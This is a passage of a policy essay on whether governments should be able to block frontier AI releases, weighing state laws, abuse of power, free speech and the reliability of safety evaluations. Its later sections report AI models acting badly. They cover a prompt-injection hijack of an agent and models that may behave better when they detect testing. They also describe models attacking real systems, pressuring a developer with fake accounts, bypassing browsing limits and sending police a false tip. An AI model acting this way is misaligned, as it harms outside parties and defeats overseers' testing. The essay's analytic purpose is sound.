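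Later events give the argument some more support. In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By early December, the White House's AI task force, SI Force, had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. They also write that Senator Schiff's bill, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

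Even so, the arrangement lacks the published standard, the single office that must give an answer and the clear route of appeal that usually make a licence tolerable to companies. Conner worries that a president could exploit this by giving one political party early access to a model, or by holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. He does not claim that either has happened.

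Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. A contributor to Tech Policy Press accepts security reviews in principle but wants public standards for them. Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reported.

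### OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a law that would make testing compulsory but leave the release decision with developers. Fatima Faisal Khan later used the same title for her critique of the proposal, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with them in place. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Minor updates would not need a new evaluation unless they crossed a set threshold.

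The law would set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it because of too few staff, too little hardware or some other constraint, the developer could release the model without penalty. The duty would also begin only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and OpenAI does not specify who would decide when it did.

Khan's main objection is that the requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI can finish evaluations on time, so "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI can finish two evaluations in that time. If three developers submit models in the same week, one of them can launch without a completed evaluation. This would be more likely if developers rushed to respond to each other's launches.

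More money would help only partly. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and argues that computing power for tests is relatively cheap. Experts are harder to get, because AI companies pay them far more than the government does. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would give CAISI a small power to delay, and Congress would have to set a firm cap on extensions so that officials couldn't block a model by repeatedly extending the deadline.

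The Institute for Security and Technology also doubts that the other pressures on developers would be enough. A developer could release a model against CAISI's advice, and neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit would undo a biological attack. OpenAI has not said when a company would be liable, or whether following the rules would protect it in court. Developers could also remove sensitive details from the transparency reports that OpenAI wants them to publish. Khan wants a regulator to receive the full reports so that it can check what was removed.

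There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it tests, which could give those companies a large say in what counts as dangerous. Khan suggests the government might do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. The lack of agreed measures would cause just as much trouble for a law that let the government block releases, and it is one of the better reasons not to add that power yet.

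### What state laws can do to a release

Three states have already made some of this disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model without certain safeguards, a release without them breaks the law. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not let it take the model down. The company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

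SB 53 also requires a developer to report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The report could satisfy the law even if its test results were alarming. After a critical safety incident, the developer has 15 days to tell the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Faster reports give officials more time to contain the damage, but the state learns of an incident only after it happens and cannot block a release.

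Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028, it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find broken promises that a company would not report. However, annual audits can miss a model launched between them, and a critical audit would not stop a release.

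None of the three would have dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's testing. Axios reported that the state laws did not cover such incidents and that the White House framework had no process for reporting them publicly. OpenAI's proposal has a similar gap because its incident reports would concern deployed models.

OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same frontier risks, so that developers face a single set of requirements. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests and hire people to run them. In the meantime, developers could face fewer enforceable duties than they do now.

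## The case against a government power to block

If a government can block releases, the public depends on officials as well as the developer to judge a model's danger correctly, and officials can be biased, badly advised or wrong. Critics make four main objections to the power. Some would leave release decisions to companies, while others want a tougher regulator than the AI companies have proposed.

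### Political abuse

An official who can stop a release can cost a company billions of dollars, and may benefit from that power without ever using it. A developer with a launch due next month has good reason to keep quiet about the government's mistakes. The favouritism that Conner fears would also be hard to detect, because each decision might look reasonable by itself.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published two warnings of this kind in October 2026. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, argued that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argued that policymakers had moved quickly to restrain AI companies, but the government's power to punish those companies still had few clear limits.

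The best-documented example is the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, which began over a military contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

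Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic a fair process before punishing it.

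On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label that Hegseth had issued under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an overly constrained model would shut down during a military operation, and it rejected the retaliation claim. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts therefore disagree about whether the government abused its power. The dispute also concerned government purchasing and did not stop Anthropic from releasing anything to the public.

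Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, judged the June order against Fable 5 by four ordinary legal principles: people should know the rules that apply to them, they should know them in advance, officials should act only where they have clear authority, and officials should treat like cases alike. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, almost nobody had expected the government to use export controls this way, and lawyers doubted that those controls were meant to cover AI models. Other companies also sold models with advanced hacking abilities, and Frazier argued that a consistent government would have restricted those too.

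When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers could not test their own models against that standard. Still, there is little evidence that the order was revenge. The report from Amazon's researchers gave officials a security reason to act, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month.

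Supporters of a power to block can reply that officials did all this without one, using procurement law and export controls that Congress did not write with AI releases in mind. A new statute could make abuse harder by listing the dangers that justify a block and excluding a company's opinions about surveillance. It could also require a judge's approval and make officials give written reasons before they act, which the officials who wrote the four-page memo did not do. Anthropic itself took this position on the day it received the Fable 5 order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

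Court review protects a company only if it is fast. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lin temporarily suspended the government's actions in March, but that the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood. Her final ruling came six months after the dispute began. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other label while it heard the case, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". OpenAI released Astra about two months after the broad launch of GPT-5.6, so a six-month wait could use up most of a model's commercial life. Anthropic's draft bill addresses this delay by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first.

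The statute would also have to replace the older powers, as Anthropic's draft tries to do. Otherwise, officials who lost in court could use export controls instead.

Favouritism is harder to prevent because officials can show it by doing nothing. A company can sue if officials block its model, but American courts rarely review an agency's decision *not* to enforce a law. If officials let a friendly company release a dangerous model, there might be nobody with the right to challenge them. Publishing the reasons for clearing models, as well as for blocking them, would at least let outsiders compare the decisions.

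### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large AI companies can afford expensive tests, and they employ many of the people who know how to design them. If these companies help write the rules, the rules may require practices they already follow and smaller competitors cannot afford.

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, shared rules for AI developers in democracies, and coordination with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because it would make the whole industry adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has.

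Karpf's most concrete argument is that evaluators would struggle to stay independent of the company. They would have desks there and the same skills as its staff. If they earned as much as the staff, the money would have to come from people invested in the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light. Bank supervisors do better, in his view, because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines.

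Karpf concludes from this that the government should enforce more. He objects that AI companies would design the blocking power, and a regulator that ignored their advice would satisfy him. Libertarians tend to draw the opposite conclusion. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) warned that high compliance costs and vague safety standards could favour incumbents and so concentrate power, an outcome Amodei himself fears. The libertarian magazine Reason put it more bluntly in *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

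Anthropic usually replies that its proposals exempt small developers. Whether a law exempts them depends on which threshold it uses. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue and modest research spending trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On rented Nvidia H100 chips at about $2 an hour, the training run would cost roughly $30 million.

- Anthropic's June framework would exempt the start-up. The model exceeds the computing threshold, but the company is far below both financial ones.
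- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would spare it their main duties, because its revenue is far below their $500 million threshold.
- The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would exempt it for now. But that bill's threshold is computing power alone, so a training run five times larger, at roughly $140 million, would bring the company in whatever it earned.
- The EU's AI Act would cover it already, because the Act has the same computing threshold as Anthropic's framework but no revenue test.

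So Anthropic's text would burden small developers less than some of the alternatives, which counts against the simplest version of the charge. However, Frazier reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance costs. Large customers, for example, might ask every supplier to meet the same standard. A threshold also doesn't help a company that has just passed it. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion.

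Thresholds also don't address Karpf's point about evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill would let a company pay its own evaluator, whose independence would be hard to verify. Congress could instead have the regulator collect a fee from every large developer and use it to hire and assign evaluators. Developers would still pay, but an evaluator would have no reason to please a particular client.

### Prior restraint and free speech

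A prior restraint is a government rule or order that stops expression before it occurs. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. If releasing a model counts as speech, a government power to block releases would likely face the same presumption.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a government power to block can survive a First Amendment challenge. Scher has a stake in the answer because he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. In their view, the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in a form that other engineers can read and discuss. It probably does not protect a model's weights, which are long lists of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads to learn what someone else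 thinks.

Part of the argument relies on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program. Federal export controls, the kind of law that the Commerce Department later used against Fable 5, required him to get a licence first. The courts treated human-readable source code as speech, but Mark and Scher read the appeal decision as leaving out object code, the version that only a machine can use. They compare model weights to object code. The case ended without a binding precedent, so another court could rule differently.

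Mark and Scher consider an obvious difficulty with their analogy. A court can roughly distinguish the functional parts of a building's plans, such as lift shafts, from the expressive parts. This is harder with a language model, because its function is to produce expression. They accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce, much as it protects a company's spending on political messages. But they regard the user as the speaker and the model as only a tool.

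Eugene Volokh, a leading First Amendment scholar, points out that the Supreme Court has protected speech by foreign propagandists, and even by the dead, because the audience has a right to hear it. By this reasoning, a model's output could deserve protection even if no human meant to say it. Mark and Scher object that a falling tree does not speak just because someone hears it. If Volokh is right, blocking a release would keep millions of people from receiving protected speech, and a court would have more reason to review the block strictly.

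The think tank TechFreedom argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that if courts ruled that the First Amendment did not apply, the government could dictate what language models may output and even what they must output. This is a serious danger in a law about content. A law about biological weapons and hacking gives officials less room to control output, provided that they cannot add to the list of dangers it covers themselves.

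Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold approval rules even if a release is speech, because courts distinguish between two kinds of prior restraint. A ban on publishing particular information, such as a newspaper article or a piece of AI research, is a classic prior restraint. The government can defend it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A licensing system with proper procedures is an administrative prior restraint, which courts are more willing to allow.

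The Supreme Court described those procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. Under the ruling, the board had to prove to a judge that it could ban a film, it could hold up the film only briefly before the judge ruled, and the judge had to decide quickly. Anthropic's draft bill fits these requirements fairly well, since the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge. Senator Schiff's bill is more open to legal challenge because the developer would have to wait for approval. A short deadline for the regulator and a fast route to court would make it safer.

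Other cases suggest that free speech claims often fail when software also does something dangerous. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was partly expressive, but upheld an order against posting it online. TikTok later argued that its recommendation algorithm was protected speech, with some support from a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media, as the Civitas Institute explains. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to the law against TikTok, but upheld the law.

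Mark and Scher think the largest obstacles to approval rules lie in administrative law. Courts will want Congress to clearly authorize such an important power, and an agency that follows the usual procedures may write its rules too slowly to keep up with AI. The First Amendment can also help a developer even if its model weights are not speech. Lin ruled for Anthropic because officials had punished the company for what it said, so she would not have needed to decide whether Claude's output was speech.

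### Unequal access and the resilience alternative

When a government blocks a release, the developer's staff can go on using the model, and perhaps so can the officials who tested it, while everyone else works with something weaker. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few companies and governments with full access to the strongest models. If AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing believe, that advantage could become very hard for anyone else to challenge.

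A government block would deny access to people who defend computer systems as well as to those who attack them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the information Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to cut off both groups.

Thierer and Thielman objected in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill would give the government comprehensive control over AI and advanced computing. The bill goes much further than a power over individual releases, so their criticism applies only in part to proposals like Anthropic's.

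Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue against relying on policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands. Such policies are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, and they leave society dependent on a few companies whose failures would affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it.

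One argument against a power to block is that defenses outside the model can be better at stopping misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually cannot distinguish a salesman from a thief, because both may request the same text. An email filter or a bank's fraud team has more context and can stop the thief without stopping the salesman. Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. For biological threats, similar defenses would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks early. These measures would work against misuse of a model from any country, including one whose weights are already public.

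Resilience takes time to build, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. AI's hacking ability has recently improved much faster than that. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as a predecessor only months older. A water utility may need years to replace its control systems. Defending against biological threats is harder still, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

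A law that lets the government block a model could still allow the developer to give it to hospitals, utilities and security researchers, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos Preview. The law could also make each block expire unless the government renews it. These provisions would meet much of the objection that a block keeps the model from defenders, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a defender. Large, well-connected organisations would probably get access before a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software.

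This compromise does not work for open-weight models, whose developers cannot choose who uses them. A regulator that allowed a closed model because of its safeguards could still block an equally capable open one, and would have to keep blocking it until similar ability was available elsewhere or society had better defences. Smaller companies and university researchers who build on open models would fall behind. Supporters of the power can answer only that some models are dangerous enough to justify this.

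### Which objections better drafting can meet

The risk of regulatory capture is an objection to a badly designed blocking power, not to every such power. Congress can exempt small companies and prevent developers from choosing their own evaluators without making it any harder to stop a dangerous model.

Political abuse is also mostly a problem of how the law is designed. Requiring officials to prove imminent harm to a judge would make it very hard for them to punish a critic, though it would also let through models whose danger is real but uncertain. No law can fully prevent officials from going easy on their friends.

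The free speech objection would defeat almost any power to block if courts treated a release as fully protected speech and demanded proof of a direct and immediate threat. The precedents make it more likely that courts would uphold a power with short deadlines and quick access to a judge.

The objection about unequal access applies to any effective blocking power, because a successful block always leaves some people with a model that others cannot have. Drafting the power better can help defenders, but open-weight developers would still bear most of the burden. That burden is easier to justify if the tests reliably identify the models that are too dangerous to release.

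## Whether tests can show that a model is too dangerous to release

Officials cannot test whether a model could help start an epidemic by letting someone try, so they have to infer the danger from test scores. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking challenges. To justify blocking its release, officials must estimate what it could do to real targets and how much harm would follow with its safeguards working. They also need a limit on how much risk the law will accept. A mistake at any of these steps can reverse the decision.

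### From a score to a verdict

A model's score can be too high if its training data included the answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, maintains a collection of tasks called HCAST. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that around 34% of these tasks (64) have public solutions, so developers have almost certainly trained their models on some of the answers. A score can also be too low if testers gave the model poor instructions or ran out of time.

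Some tests have become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. Models now score so close to the top that the tests cannot distinguish an able model from a much more able one.

Even a sound score shows only how a model performs on a set of tasks, not how it would perform in the world. METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. One of the measure's main creators wrote for METR (2026) that people overstate its precision and mistake it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Time horizons had also grown about sixfold in the nine months since METR introduced the measure, so a result can go out of date while officials are still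 debating it.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

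To estimate the harm a model's abilities could lead to, officials also have to guess how people will behave. Suppose people send a model 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon in a year and its safeguards stop 99.9% of them, so ten get through. Whether anyone dies depends on whether any of the people who sent those ten has a laboratory, the patience to use it and a real wish to kill, which no test of the model can measure.

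Testers can measure how often safeguards fail, but only against attacks they know about. In September 2025, CAISI tested models with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The gap is large enough to rank the safeguards, but testers cannot predict from either figure what will happen when someone invents a better jailbreak.

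The safeguards an evaluator examines may also not be switched on everywhere. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological filters that it had not noticed at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Mythos Preview could be reached for about two weeks through an access path that lacked the filters. Anthropic closed the path the day it discovered it, and nobody had taken the model's weights or customer data. Still, an evaluator who had tested the filters and correctly found them strong would have misjudged the risk.

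The last step is setting the pass mark. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A law that blocked every model above the threshold might therefore have stopped models that both Anthropic and METR considered low-risk, while a law based on an overall judgment of risk would have allowed them.

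Anthropic had also changed two of its thresholds since its previous report, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to do this, since the early thresholds were partly guesses, but a company that sets its own thresholds can also move them when a model gets close. A legislature would struggle to set better ones. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even hacking ability and biological danger, and that OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing relies on the phrase "severe risk" without defining it.

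### What outside testers have found

Government testers have succeeded most clearly at finding specific faults. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with text that hijacks the model when the model reads it. The attack let an outsider take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, but the product was already public by then.

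The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, about two months before ChatGPT Agent launched. OpenAI supplied versions of its models that do not refuse requests and let the testers read its safety monitor's reasoning. The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI addressed some with engineering fixes and others by retraining its filters.

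These results support testing models before release, whether or not officials can block a release. They are weaker evidence that a test can show that a model is safe to release. One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but testers who find none in a week could easily have missed one.

In a more recent test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by the British institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or had noticed they were being tested. In March, METR (2026) had raised the same concern about models noticing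 tests when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its developer's work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No single test score could show whether a model will act on aims of its own, so developers have started to write arguments about the risk instead. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible".

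Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is far longer and bases its case on misalignment on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's protections would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. It rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. According to The Next Web, the company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain.

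In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

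The review was fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning still matters a great deal for a power to block releases. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks ability weakens with every new model, and METR did not find the remaining arguments strong enough to replace it.

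METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in the spring. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

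The same thing happened with sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. In both cases, some of the best evidence that the model was safe to release came from its release, so a regulator deciding beforehand would not have had it.

More access gave METR better evidence but did not improve what anyone else could check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that this information could help other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put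 it together, so a second opinion would help. A regulator or judge with the right to see the full record could at least check the hidden evidence.

### How often would a block be right?

When dangerous models are rare, even a fairly good test is wrong about many of the models it blocks. For illustration, suppose developers want to release 20 frontier models in a year, and 2 are dangerous enough that the law should stop them. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. On average, it blocks 1.6 dangerous models (80% of 2) and 0.9 safe ones (5% of 18), so 64% of its 2.5 blocks are correct.

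If the same test catches only 40% of dangerous models, it lets through an average of 1.2 a year, and fewer than half of the models it blocks are dangerous. Regulators could respond by making the test stricter. The table's last row assumes that the stricter test would catch 95% of the dangerous models but clear only 70% of the safe ones.

| Test | Dangerous models blocked | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
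|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, clears 95% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 64% |
| Catches 40%, clears 95% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Catches 95%, clears 70% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 26% |

The strict test may be the best of the three, although about three quarters of its blocks are mistakes. Compared with the test in the top row, it stops 0.3 more dangerous models a year and blocks 4.5 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does at least 15 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. Most people would easily accept that ratio for a model that could start an epidemic, but they might not for one that makes ordinary fraud somewhat cheaper.

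Nobody knows the real error rates of these tests. A hospital can check a blood test against which patients later fall ill, but no released AI model has yet caused a catastrophe that researchers could check their tests against. Researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether a test finds the fault, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so this probably makes the test look better than it is.

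### Harm that a release test misses

A test at release cannot prevent harm the model causes earlier, including during other tests. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real systems during hacking evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

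Anthropic needed several attempts to find out how often this had happened. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff gathering material for METR found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

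In all four cases the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access and had switched off the safeguards that released models have. These conditions make the behaviour less alarming but do not fully explain it. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow, since the models kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop and never hid what they had done. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

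Anthropic had earlier given a more reassuring account in a letter to Congress, which described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked this back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that includes the quotation, along with Amodei's reply. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. A regulator that relied on the developer's interpretation of the test would have started with a wrong interpretation.

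Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes milder cases on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local governments. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic judged the impact minimal, briefed the White House and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

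Fortune described one of these cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that had already been on sale for most of a year, so blocking dangerous new releases would not have prevented the episode.

Outside reviewers can examine a company's internal use of its models without waiting for a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' best internal models and studied whether AI agents inside the companies might escape their developers' control. A government could require such reviews at fixed intervals, but it would also need the power to restrict internal use to act on the findings.

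Users can also make a model more capable after it has passed its tests. Suppose it succeeds at a difficult task in 10% of attempts, which a tester might reasonably call unreliable. If a user can check each result automatically and let the model try 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Users can also retrain an open-weight model on the task.

New tools can also make a model more dangerous after it has been tested. Qiao and colleagues observe that recent gains come less from models alone than from systems that combine them with tools and a working environment. A model that can only describe an experiment becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to laboratory equipment, and the company that adds the connection may never have dealt with the model's developer. Qiao and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to roll back or shut down a system after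 deployment. Regulators could also repeat tests when a model gains important new tools, but developers change their products constantly, so regulators would have to decide which changes matter.

### Who bears the burden when tests are weak?

Opponents of a power to block usually conclude from this that governments should improve the tests before making them binding. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a law passed too early may lock in ineffective rules, while one passed too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. It proposes disclosure first and stricter law later, much as Anthropic did earlier, but would also have government bodies check companies' claims.

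This argument would be stronger if tests were clearly catching up with models. Anthropic's saturated research tests suggest that tests can instead fall further behind, and a legislature that waits for a reliable test of loss of control cannot know when to expect one. Singer and colleagues do not treat SB 53 as enough either. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government hears about serious incidents.

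Supporters of a power to block releases argue the opposite. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, they say, the company that wants to sell it should have to show that it is safe, rather than leave the public to bear the risk of finding out. The developer can also reduce the uncertainty more easily than anyone else, because it has the model, the transcripts and most of the experts.

METR's October review shows that the same evidence can lead to opposite outcomes depending on who has the burden of proof. The reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, so the government would have lost if it had to prove that the models were dangerous. But they also found Anthropic's case for safety far from adequate, so a strict regulator could have refused permission if Anthropic had to prove that the models were safe.

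If developers bore the whole burden of proof and none could satisfy the regulator, it would block all 20 models in the example, though only 2 are dangerous. The regulator could also justify refusing any company it disliked, since no developer can prove that a model has no hidden faults. If the government bore the whole burden, it would block almost nothing with tests this weak, and both dangerous models would go on sale.

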